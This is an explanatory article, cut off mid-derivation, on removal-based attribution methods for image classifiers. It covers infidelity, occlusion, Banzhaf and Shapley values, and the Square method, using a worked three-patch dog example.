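# Infidelity-minimising attribution methods for image classifiers

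## How removing parts of an image explains a classifier's decision

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "dog", "cat" or "bannister". Modern classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts millions of internal numbers until the outputs match labelled examples, but a person cannot tell from those numbers why the classifier labelled a particular picture a dog. Attribution methods try to explain such decisions. For one picture and one class, they produce an attribution map, which is a list of numbers, one per pixel or block of pixels, recording how much each part contributed to the classifier's output for that class. Software usually displays the map as a heatmap over the picture.

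Many attribution methods work by removing part of the image, running the classifier again and measuring how far the output falls. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 published removal-based methods, for images and other data, and found that they differ in just three choices: how to remove a part, which output to measure, and how to combine the results of many removals into one number per part. Infidelity-minimising methods make the third choice by picking the map whose numbers best predict how the output changes when parts of the image are removed.

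A classifier with K classes first computes K raw scores, called logits, and predicts the class with the largest score. The softmax then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Removing part of an image can affect the score and the probability differently. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes and every score except the one for "dog" is 0. A dog score of 15 gives a probability of 0.9997, and a score of 12 gives 0.994, so a sizeable drop in the score can barely change the probability. The probability of "dog" can also fall because the score for "wolf" rises. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) uses the raw score and keeps the class fixed, so it measures the dog score even when the covered picture scores higher for "cat".

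There are two reasons to remove blocks of pixels instead of single pixels. First, removing randomly scattered pixels has little effect because, as Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, the surrounding pixels still carry nearly all the information. Second, using blocks reduces the number of parts to test. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels, and an image with n parts, each either kept or removed, has 2ⁿ possible versions. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divides each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, which are blocks of pixels kept or removed as a unit. That still leaves about 563 trillion combinations, but a few thousand runs of the classifier can reveal something useful about the importance of 49 patches, and rather little about that of 50,176 pixels. However, the resulting map cannot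 show anything finer than a patch.

### What stands in for a removed patch

A network of this kind needs a value for every pixel, so a removed patch must be filled with something else, called the replacement (many papers call it the baseline). Black and grey are common choices. *Hide and Seek* (2026) includes a fill with the average colour of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. This colour is a dull grey, with red, green and blue values of (124, 116, 104) on a scale from 0 to 255. Other methods blur the patch or use a second, generative model to fill it with something plausible.

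None of these replacements is neutral. Blurring destroys fine detail, but *Hide and Seek* notes that the region's average colour typically survives. Covert and colleagues don't count blurring as full removal, because the output still depends on the supposedly removed pixels, and a large, smooth object such as a mountain stays more or less intact. Painting a region black changes nothing if it is already black, so a dog's black nose gets a score of zero however much the network relies on it.

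Attribution scores are always relative to the values that replace the removed inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the replacement for each input is 0, neither has any effect without the other, and each receives half the credit. Changing only the first replacement to 1 means that removing the first input has no effect, so the second input receives all the credit, even though the model and the picture are the same.

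A more worrying problem is that pictures with black squares in them look like nothing in the training data, and networks can react to the squares themselves. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out patches unrelated to the tumour flips the label to "healthy", even though the tumour is still in plain view. An attribution method that treats the drop in the "tumor" score as a measure of the patches' importance will wrongly credit them with supporting the diagnosis. Sridhar and colleagues also found that a simple linear correction to the network's output scores reduces this bias without retraining.

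In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better replacement for the removed pixels could avoid this problem. They tried noise, single colours, local averages, shuffled pixels and replacements that preserve part of the image's frequency content. They measured how far the class scores fell, as a sign that information had been removed, and how far the altered image lay from ordinary images in the network's internal representation. No replacement did well on both measures, and filling the gap with a generative model did not solve the problem either. For most replacements, the network made confident predictions even when the replacement filled the whole image. The score on a "blank" image therefore need not be near zero, which matters later, when attribution scores are supposed to add up to the difference between the original image's score and the blank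 image's score.

### A picture with three patches

Suppose a picture of a dog is divided into three patches. Patch A contains the head, and patches B and C each contain half of the body. The classifier gives the picture a dog score of 12 if the head or both halves of the body are visible, and 0 otherwise. The numbers are invented, and no real network behaves this simply, but the example is small enough to show every possible removal in one table. The second column marks each removed patch with a 1, in the order A, B, C.

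| Patches kept | Removed patches, z | Dog score | Fall from the full image, g(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | (0, 0, 0) | 12 | 0 |
| A, B | (0, 0, 1) | 12 | 0 |
| A, C | (0, 1, 0) | 12 | 0 |
| B, C | (1, 0, 0) | 12 | 0 |
| A | (0, 1, 1) | 12 | 0 |
| B | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 12 |
| C | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 12 |
| none | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 12 |

An attribution map has to compress these eight rows into three numbers. This loses some information, and the goal is to lose as little as possible.

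### Infidelity as prediction error

Yeh and colleagues measure the loss with a quantity they named infidelity:

INFD(φ) = E[ (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here x is the image, written as a list of pixel values, and f(x) is the classifier's score for the chosen class. The vector I lists the amount to subtract from each pixel, which is zero where the image is unchanged. If a pixel is painted black, its entry in I is the pixel's full value. If it is painted grey, the entry is the pixel's value minus the value of grey. The altered image is then x − I, and the actual fall in score is f(x) − f(x − I).

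The other half of the bracket, I·φ, is the prediction. It multiplies each pixel's change by that pixel's entry in the attribution map φ and adds up the products. Squaring the difference between the predicted and actual change in the classifier's output makes overestimates and underestimates both count, and gives large errors more weight. E takes the average over a perturbation distribution, which sets which changes to try and how often. An infidelity of zero means that the map predicts the effect of every change in this distribution without error, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy for other changes.

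The measure builds on a proposal by Ancona and colleagues (2018), who calculated the correlation between the summed scores of a set of pixels and the fall in output when those pixels are set to zero. Yeh and colleagues replaced correlation with squared error, partly because it is easier to optimise. Unlike correlation, squared error also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score in a map doubles the predicted falls.

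Moving from pixels to patches takes one step. In the formula as it stands, φ holds rates, so much score per unit of pixel brightness. If every change either leaves a pixel alone or swaps it completely for its replacement, one can multiply each rate by the difference between the pixel and its replacement, and the result is a contribution in units of score. Adding these up within a patch gives one number per patch. (Yeh and colleagues call the rates "local" and the multiplied version "global", and caution against comparing one kind with the other.) From here on φ stands for the patch numbers, and z for a list of 0s and 1s in which a 1 marks a removed patch. Readers who go to the literature should watch out for this, because Sarpong and Commey, like many others, use 1 for a patch that stays. With

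g(z) = f(full image) − f(image without the patches marked in z)

the formula becomes

INFD(φ) = E[ (z·φ − g(z))² ]

The map (8, 2, 2) for the dog predicts that removing A and B will lower the score by 8 + 2 = 10 points. The actual drop is 12, so the squared error is 4. The map predicts a drop of 4 points for removing B and C, but the score does not change, so the squared error is 16. If these were the only two removals, and equally likely, the infidelity would be the average of the two squared errors, 10.

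Finding the best map is now an ordinary least-squares problem, the same calculation that fits a straight line to data. Each removal is a data point, z holds the inputs, g(z) is the target, and the entries of φ are the coefficients. The fit has no intercept, meaning no constant term, so a removal of nothing always comes with a predicted fall of zero. Multiplying out the square gives a quadratic function of φ that can never go below zero, and setting its derivative to zero gives

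E[z zᵀ] φ = E[z g(z)]

In the matrix on the left, the entry for patches i and j is the probability that a removal includes both. On the right, the entry for patch i is the average fall, counting every removal that leaves patch i in place as zero. When the matrix has an inverse, exactly one map solves the equation, and it has the lowest possible infidelity. Yeh and colleagues prove the general version for pixels.

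The simplest rule removes one patch at a time, each with probability one third. Because two patches are never removed together, the matrix has 1/3 along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the equation splits into three, one for each patch. Each patch's best number is then the fall in score when that patch alone is removed. This is the occlusion score, one of the oldest attribution methods for neural networks, and Yeh and colleagues list it as a special case of their optimum. Other rules, such as removing square windows or removing each patch with probability one half, produce different best maps.

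The most extreme rule always removes everything. Then z is always (1, 1, 1), the matrix has no inverse, and the equation reduces to φ_A + φ_B + φ_C = 12. The maps (12, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 4) both satisfy it. This rule still guarantees completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the output on the full image minus the output on the replacement image.

### Patches as players in a game

Game theorists have long studied how to divide a joint result among the people who produced it. A cooperative game has a set N of n players, and every group S of players has a value v(S), the amount it can earn on its own. For an image classifier, the players are patches of the image, and v(S) is the classifier's score when only the patches in S remain visible. The marginal contribution of patch i to a group S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the rise in score when patch i is added to S.

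The occlusion score uses a single marginal contribution, the one a patch makes when it joins all the others:

occlusion score of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

The Banzhaf value, which began as a measure of power in voting bodies, takes the plain average over every group of the other patches:

Banzhaf value of i = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i, including the empty one, and there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ of these. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, sums over the same groups with different weights:

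Shapley value of i = (1 / n) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

|S| is the number of patches in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size one can form from the other patches. The weights look arbitrary until one pictures the patches arriving in random order, each taking credit for the rise in score at the moment it appears. The Shapley value is a patch's average credit over all possible orders.

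In the dog example, patch A adds 12 points when it joins no other patch, B alone or C alone, and 0 when it joins B and C together. Its Banzhaf value is the average of these four contributions, 36/4 = 9. Patch B adds 12 points only when it joins C alone, so its Banzhaf value is 12/4 = 3. By symmetry, C's value is also 3.

The Shapley value averages each patch's contribution over the six orders in which the patches can be added. In the four orders where A comes first or second, adding A raises the score from 0 to 12. In the order B, C, A, adding C completes the body and raises the score to 12, and in the order C, B, A, adding B does. Patch A therefore gets 4/6 of 12, or 8, while B and C get 2 each.

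| | A (head) | B (half of body) | C (half of body) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | 9 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Shapley value | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

Nagarajan and colleagues give a procedure that covers both averages and makes the difference between them easier to see. It draws the number of other patches present, then picks a random group of that size. For the Shapley value, the numbers 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely here. For the Banzhaf value, their probabilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which favours middle-sized groups. Patch A contributes 12 points on average with no other patch present, 12 with one and 0 with two, so its Shapley value is 8 and its Banzhaf value is 9. The procedure also covers the occlusion score, which puts all the weight on the largest group.

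Only the Shapley values add up to 12, the difference between the full picture and the blank one. Among all averages whose weights depend only on group size, the Shapley value is the only one that always has completeness. Covert and colleagues describe a different guarantee for the Banzhaf value, that a patch made by merging two others receives the sum of their values. If B and C become a single patch "body", its Banzhaf value is 6, which is 3 + 3. Its Shapley value is also 6, although B and C had only 4 between them before. Merging them also lowers the head's score to 6 under both methods. The choice of patch boundaries can therefore matter as much as the choice of formula.

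An attribution map also ranks the patches, and two popular evaluation scores use only this ranking. To compute the insertion score, one starts from the replacement image, adds pixels or patches from the highest attribution to the lowest, and measures the area under the class probability curve, where a larger area is better. To compute the deletion score, one starts from the full image and removes pixels or patches in the same order, and a smaller area is better. Replacements cause problems for both scores. When Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on the same network, the deletion score's ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. The insertion score's ranking was more stable, but 80 per cent of the score accumulated while the images were still far from normal.

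### Redundant evidence and the row of zeros

In the occlusion row, every patch scores zero. Yet the classifier clearly uses the image, since its score falls from 12 to 0 when the whole image is removed. The map also has an infidelity of exactly zero under the rule that removes one patch at a time, because it correctly predicts that removing any single patch will not change the score.

Occlusion fails here because the evidence is redundant. The picture contains two separate pieces of evidence, the head and the complete body, and either is enough. If A is removed, the body still keeps the score up, and if B or C is removed, the head does. With an all-or-nothing score like this one, a patch gets an occlusion score above zero only if it belongs to every set of patches that is sufficient on its own, and no patch here does. In a real network the drops would be small rather than exactly zero. Covert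 and colleagues warn that correlated features can get near-zero scores even when they matter a great deal as a group. The Banzhaf and Shapley values avoid this problem because they also test each patch in pictures where the other evidence is missing.

*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a search on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, each cut into 49 patches, for small sets of patches that alone kept the network's confidence at 90 per cent or more of its original level. About 30 per cent of the pictures had more than one such set, even when two sets could share no more than one patch. The true share may be higher, because the search follows only the most promising combinations and can miss some. However, the search measured confidence, which barely changes near the top of its range, and a raw score might have dropped more noticeably. *Generating Part-Based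 Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) applies the same kind of search to irregular segments instead of squares, blurring the rest of the image, and also collects several sufficient sets for a single picture.

The zeros still correctly show what happens when one patch is removed and everything else stays, which is sometimes what a user wants to know. Nagarajan and colleagues study a case where the averages mislead instead. They added a red marker to every dog picture in a training set and to some of the cat pictures, so the marker became a sign of "dog" and could lower the score for "cat". Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the marker alone raises the cat score from 0 to 4, the cat alone gives 12, and the two together give 10. The marker's occlusion score is −2, which is correct for the picture as it stands. Its Banzhaf and Shapley values are both the average of 4 and −2,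 which is +1, so anyone reading the map would conclude that the marker raised the cat score.

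## Removing square windows: the Square method of 2019

Yeh and colleagues proposed the Square method as a compromise between removing one patch at a time, which misses redundant evidence, and trying every combination. The method removes square windows of pixels, records how far the class score falls each time, and finds the attribution scores, one per pixel, that best predict those falls. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph has only 43,681 possible 16 by 16 windows.

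### The best map for any kind of change

Square is a special case of a general formula that covers complete removal, partial darkening and random noise. As before, I is the list of amounts subtracted from each pixel.

The derivation starts by spreading the fall in score over the pixels. Imagine moving in a straight line from the altered image, x − I, back to the original, x. At every point on the way, the gradient ∇f gives the rate at which the score rises per unit of brightness in each pixel. Averaging the gradient along the line gives the integrated gradient, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced as an attribution method in 2017:

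IG(f, x, I) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + (t − 1)I) dt

Multiplying each pixel's average rate by the change in that pixel, and adding up the products, recovers the fall exactly. This is the fundamental theorem of calculus, and it amounts to completeness for the change I:

I·IG = f(x) − f(x − I)

Substituting this into the infidelity formula gives

INFD(φ) = E[ (I·(φ − IG))² ]

Setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero gives E[I Iᵀ (φ − IG)] = 0. Here I Iᵀ is a matrix whose entry for pixels i and j is the change in i times the change in j. If the average of this matrix has an inverse, the best map is

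φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[I Iᵀ IG(f, x, I)]

The integrated gradient is less essential here than it looks. It enters only through the product I·IG, which is the fall in score, so any other list of rates with the same product gives the same answer. Suppose one pixel changes by 1, another by 2, and the score falls by 6. The rates (6, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2) all account for a fall of 6, and each contributes 6 × (1, 2) = (6, 12) to the right-hand average. One can therefore skip the gradients, run the classifier on the original and altered images, and use the difference. Sarpong and Commey write the optimum this way:

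φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))]

This is the least-squares equation from the dog example, with pixel changes in place of 0s and 1s.

Yeh and colleagues kept the gradient version because it resembles SmoothGrad, a 2017 method that averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. The resemblance is clearest with a single pixel. If a change of 1 lowers the score by 3, and an equally likely change of 2 lowers it by 10, the average rates are 3 and 5. The formula weights each rate by the square of the change, giving (1 × 3 + 4 × 5)/5 = 4.6. With many pixels the weights are matrices, and the result can lie outside the range of the rates.

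If the changes shrink towards zero and affect one pixel at a time, the best map approaches the plain gradient. The paper also recovers the Shapley value by weighting removals according to how many pixels they take out.

### Two new methods

Yeh and colleagues used the formula to build two methods, which differ only in the changes they make to the image. Noisy Baseline replaces the whole image every time, but adds fresh random noise to the replacement. With a fixed replacement, many maps would tie for the lowest infidelity, as they do under the rule that always removes everything. Independent noise in each pixel adds its variance to every diagonal entry of E[I Iᵀ], which makes the matrix invertible, so only one map minimises infidelity. That map satisfies a looser form of completeness that allows for noise in the replacement.

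Square picks a square window at random and removes everything inside it, including the neighbours that would make up for scattered missing pixels.

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues had already removed windows for the same reason in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017). Their method slides a window across the picture and fills it with plausible values, sampled from a statistical model that takes the surrounding pixels into account. They expected that removing a single pixel would have no effect, but they measured an effect, so the argument about neighbours holds only approximately. However, they found the positive and negative signs in the single-pixel maps hard to interpret.

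Zintgraf and colleagues give each pixel the average effect of the windows that covered it, while Square fits scores so that those inside each window add up to the effect of removing it. Suppose the three patches of the dog picture lie in a row, A, B, C, and the only windows are AB and BC, equally likely. Removing AB lowers the classifier's score by 12, and removing BC leaves it unchanged. Averaging gives A 12, B 6 and C 0, which would predict a fall of 18 for AB instead of 12. Square fits a map with φ_A + φ_B = 12 and φ_B + φ_C = 0.

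### When many maps fit equally well

Two equations cannot determine three numbers. Every map of the form (12 − t, t, −t) satisfies both equations and has an infidelity of zero, including (12, 0, 0) and (8, 4, −4). The matrix E[z zᵀ] has the rows (½, ½, 0), (½, 1, ½) and (0, ½, ½), and it has no inverse because multiplying it by (1, −1, 1) gives zero. Adding any multiple of (1, −1, 1) to a map leaves its predictions for both windows unchanged.

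A common way to choose is the pseudo-inverse, which returns the best-fitting map with the smallest sum of squared scores. Here it picks (8, 4, −4), whose sum of 96 is the lowest for any t, compared with 144 for (12, 0, 0). Adding patch C never lowers the model's score in any of the eight versions of the picture, yet anyone reading this map would conclude that C counts against "dog". C's score is negative only because B is given some of the credit for AB, which C then has to cancel in BC. The scores also add up to 8 instead of 12.

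The other map is hardly better, since it assigns zero to B and C even though together they are enough for the full score. The Shapley values (8, 2, 2) are at least equal for B and C, despite their infidelity of 10 on these two windows.

Real pictures have the same shortage of equations. If all the windows are the same size, larger than one pixel, and stay inside the frame, there are always fewer window positions than pixels. For example, 16-by-16 windows have 43,681 positions, while the picture has 50,176 pixels.

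Black pixels are also a problem when the replacement is black, because a black pixel's entry in I is then always zero and the matrix has a row of zeros. This happens in every picture in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on a black background. Yeh and colleagues avoid this by fitting to the list z, in which a black pixel inside the window still counts as removed.

A good mixture of windows isn't enough if one samples too few. Yeh and colleagues sampled 20,000 windows to compute each map. Each window gives one equation, and 20,000 equations cannot determine the 50,176 scores of a 224 by 224 picture. For ImageNet they grouped pixels into blocks of 2 by 2, mainly to save memory. This reduces the number of scores to 12,544, but there are still fewer than two sampled windows per score.

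Their other remedy is to add a small number λ to every diagonal entry of the matrix, which they found made the maps much more stable. This is ridge regression, which minimises the infidelity plus λ times the sum of squared scores and always has exactly one solution. In the dog example, λ = 0.1 gives roughly (6.9, 3.8, −3.1) and λ = 0.5 gives (4.5, 3, −1.5). As λ approaches zero, the solution approaches the pseudo-inverse solution. A larger λ shrinks C's negative score, but no value of λ removes it.

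### Window size and overlap

Mixing windows of different sizes supplies some of the missing equations. Yeh and colleagues used squares from 1 by 1 to 10 by 10 pixels on MNIST, up to 15 by 15 on CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes), and from 10 by 10 to 30 by 30 on ImageNet. The table below shows the effect of mixing sizes on the dog picture. All the windows in a row are equally likely.

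| Windows removed | A (head) | B (half of body) | C (half of body) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB, BC (pseudo-inverse) | 8 | 4 | −4 | 8 |
| A, B, C, AB, BC | 4.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 6 |
| A, B, C, AB, BC, ABC | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

The matrix is invertible in the last two rows, but C still gets a negative score in one of them. Adding the removal of the whole picture raises C's score to zero, while B's remains 3, even though B and C have exactly the same effect in this model. Their scores differ because of their positions. No window can cover A and C without also covering B, so the fit never includes the removal of A and C without B, which would lower the model's score by 12.

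Position also matters near the edges of a real image. If 10 by 10 windows have to stay inside a 28 by 28 image, a pixel near the centre lies in 100 of the 361 possible windows, while a corner pixel lies in only one.

If the windows do not overlap, the best total for each window is its occlusion score, and the fit does not determine how that total is divided among the window's pixels. Overlap gives finer detail but takes more runs of the classifier. For ordinary occlusion, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 16-pixel squares moved in steps of 8 pixels, which takes 729 runs on a 224 by 224 image and divides it into 784 cells of 8 by 8 pixels. A least-squares fit with the same windows would again have fewer equations than unknown scores.

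Window size involves a similar compromise. Zintgraf and colleagues chose windows of 10 by 10 pixels for ImageNet because smaller ones gave signs that were hard to read and very large ones gave blurry maps. But a small window can reveal redundancy only between neighbouring parts. In a photograph with one dog on the far left and another on the far right, every window of 30 by 30 pixels leaves at least one dog whole. If either dog alone is enough for the full score, Square will give both dogs scores near zero, as occlusion would.

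### How Square compared with older methods

In 2019 Yeh and colleagues compared Square with three gradient-based methods and with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of removals. One of the gradient-based methods, guided backpropagation, passes only positive signals back through the network. The table gives the average infidelity over 50 images, measured by removing random squares. Lower is better, and numbers are comparable only within a column.

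| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.15 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | none |
| Square | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

KernelSHAP has no ImageNet result because it produced only noise on pictures of that size, even with pixels grouped in blocks.

Before scoring a map, Yeh and colleagues multiplied it by whatever constant made its predictions fit best. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, give the constant as

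β = E[ (I·φ)(f(x) − f(x − I)) ] / E[ (I·φ)² ]

Scaling by β prevents a map from scoring worse just because its values are too large or too small overall. But β can be negative, so reversing every sign in a map would not change its infidelity.

Square was bound to do well here because it minimises the quantity in the table. When Yeh and colleagues switched to the removals that define the Shapley value, KernelSHAP had the lowest infidelity. Square's error of 2.27 on CIFAR-10 is more informative than its rank because, apart from sampling error, it is the lowest that any map can achieve on these removals.

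Noisy Baseline did similarly well on the kind of change it was designed for. Its infidelity on MNIST was 0.51, compared with 1.52 for the best of the other methods, a smoothed version of integrated gradients. Gevaert and colleagues later used both kinds of change to score 14 attribution methods on eight datasets, but did not include Square or Noisy Baseline.

Square also looks better in the paper's pictures. In one ImageNet example, only Square highlighted an entire bannister, and it picked out dark objects more consistently than the gradient methods did. This is partly because the gradient maps in this comparison multiply each pixel's rate by its difference from black, so dark pixels get small scores almost automatically.

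Yeh and colleagues also ran Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 test of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. They randomised the last-layer weights of ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, and compared the maps before and after. With the signs of the scores included, the rank correlation was between 0.10 and 0.18 for every method. With the signs ignored, it was 0.28 for Square and between 0.57 and 0.62 for the gradient methods, so Square's maps changed the most.

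This is a fairly mild test, because randomising only the last layer keeps everything the earlier layers have learned about edges, textures and shapes. A map of pure noise would also pass, with a correlation near zero, so passing shows that a map changes with the weights but is little evidence that the map is right. Sarpong and Commey add that results of this kind depend on the implementation, the network and the dataset.

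### The bird and frog study

For a small study with people in the same paper, Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on images with a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption naming the animal in the other. For the first classifier, picture and caption always agreed, and it came to rely on the picture. It was right 90 per cent of the time with the picture alone and 50 per cent with the caption alone. For the second, they randomised the picture in 60 per cent of cases, so the classifier learned to rely on the caption. It was right 98 per cent of the time with the caption alone and 50 per cent with the picture alone.

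Sixteen people then looked at attribution maps and guessed which half the classifier relied on. Each person did eight tasks, one for every combination of two classifiers and four methods.

| Method | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Infidelity-minimising map | 0.00 | 0.88 |

That makes 32 guesses per method. People guessed correctly 28 times with the winning map and 15, 16 and 17 times with the others, while chance would give 16 on average. Yeh and colleagues note that infidelity and human accuracy rank the methods in broadly the same order, but the three gradient methods are separated by only one correct guess at each step in that ranking.

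The gap between 28 and 17 is much harder to attribute to chance, but the winning map was not Square. It minimised infidelity for just two changes, removing the left half and removing the right half, and people had to choose between those same two halves. Because the halves don't overlap, some map always fits both falls in score perfectly, which explains the infidelity of 0.00. In effect, the map displayed the fall in score without the picture and the fall without the caption, and people only had to see which was larger.

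Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the choice of comparisons in such a test must be justified by the setting in which people will use the explanation. Comparing the two halves is justified here because the only question was which half mattered. For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows in advance where to divide the image. Yeh and colleagues suggest using a caption detector to find the region to remove, but someone must still suspect the caption first.

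### Stability and smoothing

On ImageNet, Square had the lowest infidelity of all the methods and also the least stable maps. Yeh and colleagues measure stability with max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map that a small change in the image can cause:

SENS(φ, x, r) = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖, over all images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

They scaled each map to length 1, let every pixel change by at most 0.1 and took the largest difference among 50 random changes. The true maximum may be higher, because a random search can miss the worst case, as *FRInGe* (2026) notes about its own version of the measure.

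Square scored 1.33 on ImageNet, against 1.16 for the gradient and 0.93 for integrated gradients. Two uncorrelated maps of length 1 are √2, or about 1.41, apart, so the worst of the 50 altered copies typically had a map that barely resembled the original's. This makes the result with randomised weights harder to interpret, because maps this unstable would tend to have low correlations anyway. But on MNIST, Square scored 0.24, the best result in that comparison.

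A map can change a lot without its infidelity getting worse. In the dog example, moving from (12, 0, 0) to (8, 4, −4) is a change of 0.61 after scaling, but the predictions for both windows stay the same. A similar effect may contribute to the instability on ImageNet, where there were few windows for each score.

Low sensitivity alone doesn't show that an attribution map is good, since a map that is the same for every image has a max-sensitivity of zero. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) includes such constant maps as controls in a test on 184 images. Three gradient-based methods did worse than the constant maps on both measures. Their max-sensitivities were between 0.91 and 1.09, and their infidelities were 1.22 to 3.31, compared with about 1.1 to 1.2 for the constant maps.

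The usual way to stabilise a map is to smooth it by averaging the maps of many slightly altered copies of the image. Yeh and colleagues prove that the max-sensitivity of the smoothed map is never higher than the average max-sensitivity of the maps that went into it. Smoothing can also make the map more accurate.

They illustrate this with a function of two inputs, a and b, whose gradient keeps switching between (1, 0) and (0, 1). At the point (20, 11.9), the function equals 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), so b appears irrelevant. At (20, 12.1), the gradient is (0, 1), so only b appears to matter. Raising b from 11.9 to 15.9 increases the function from 16 to 18. The gradient averaged over a wide area is close to (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts a rise of 4 × 0.5 = 2.

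Their theorem says when this works in general:

INFD(smoothed map at x) ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average INFD of the original maps near x

Both constants are measured relative to the average squared error from using a neighbouring image's map to predict the falls in score for x. C₁ is the amount by which the falls differ between x and its neighbours, as a fraction of that error. It is small when the classifier behaves much the same on all these images while the maps vary. C₂ is the fraction of the error that remains after averaging the maps. It is never more than 1, and it is small when some maps predict too much and others too little, so that their mistakes cancel. If C₁ is 0.01 and C₂ is 0.5, the smoothed map's infidelity is at most 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent, of the neighbours' average. If C₁ rises to 0.09, the limit becomes 125 per cent and no longer guarantees an improvement.

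The paper states that the theorem holds for C₁ up to 1/√2 (about 0.71), but this cannot be right. At C₁ = 0.5 the right-hand side of the bound is negative, while the left-hand side is an average of squares and so cannot be negative. The bound makes sense only for C₁ below 1/4.

In the experiments, smoothing lowered infidelity and max-sensitivity or left them about the same. On MNIST, it cut infidelity from 2.75 to 1.52 and max-sensitivity from 0.77 to 0.22 for the version of integrated gradients that gives rates per unit of brightness. On CIFAR-10, the infidelity of integrated gradients barely fell, from 16.03 to 15.90. But more smoothing isn't always better. When Yeh and colleagues widened the averaging area for gradient maps on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell and then rose.

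*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye, 2024) reports that heavier smoothing makes maps more stable but less faithful. This does not contradict the theorem, because Ye measures faithfulness by how close the smoothed map stays to the original gradient map, while infidelity measures how well a map predicts the classifier's output. A smoothed map can move away from the gradient and predict the output better, as in the example with a and b.

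Another option is to change the network. Yeh and colleagues repeated the MNIST comparison on a network trained to resist adversarial changes, small alterations designed to cause mistakes. Square's infidelity fell from 0.46 to 0.06 and its max-sensitivity from 0.24 to 0.11, and every other method improved too. Some of the drop in infidelity may be because the new network's score changes less when pixels are removed, and smaller changes leave smaller squared errors. The new maps also explain a different classifier, so they don't help someone who needs to understand the original one.

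## Removing each patch with probability one half: the Banzhaf value

Removing each patch independently with probability 1/2 covers the combinations that square windows miss, such as removing A and C from the dog picture while leaving B. All 2ⁿ versions of a picture with n patches are equally likely, so two distant patches are removed together as often as two neighbours. The matrix E[z zᵀ] has 1/2 on its diagonal and 1/4 everywhere else. It always has an inverse, so exactly one map has the lowest infidelity.

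That map differs from the list of Banzhaf values only in that the same constant is added to every patch's score. The constant appears because the Banzhaf values are the slopes of the best linear fit with an intercept, and the infidelity formula has no intercept.

### The slopes of the best linear fit

Suppose first that we allow an intercept, so the predicted fall in score is b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + bₙzₙ. The proof is easier with centred variables, so let uᵢ = zᵢ − 1/2, which is +1/2 when patch i is missing and −1/2 when it is present. This recoding changes the intercept but not the slopes.

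Now list all 2ⁿ versions of the picture as rows, with one column of +1/2s and −1/2s per patch. Each column adds up to zero, because every patch is missing from exactly half of the versions. Multiplying two different columns row by row gives +1/4 where both patches are missing or both are present, and −1/4 where only one is missing. Each case covers half of the rows, so the products also add up to zero. Columns with this property are orthogonal, and they split the least-squares problem into a separate problem for each patch:

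bᵢ = Σ uᵢ g / Σ uᵢ² = (4 / 2ⁿ) × Σ uᵢ g

The factor uᵢ counts half of each fall as positive when patch i is missing and half as negative when it is present. Therefore

bᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × (total fall without patch i − total fall with patch i)

Each version of the picture without patch i can be paired with the version that contains the same other patches, S, plus patch i. The falls in score for the two versions differ by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), since the full picture's score cancels out. The average of these differences over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs is the Banzhaf value of patch i.

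In the dog example, the slopes are therefore 9 for A and 3 each for B and C. With centred variables the intercept is the average fall, 4.5. Going back to 0s and 1s subtracts half the sum of the slopes, which gives 4.5 − 7.5 = −3. The best prediction is

−3 + 9z_A + 3z_B + 3z_C

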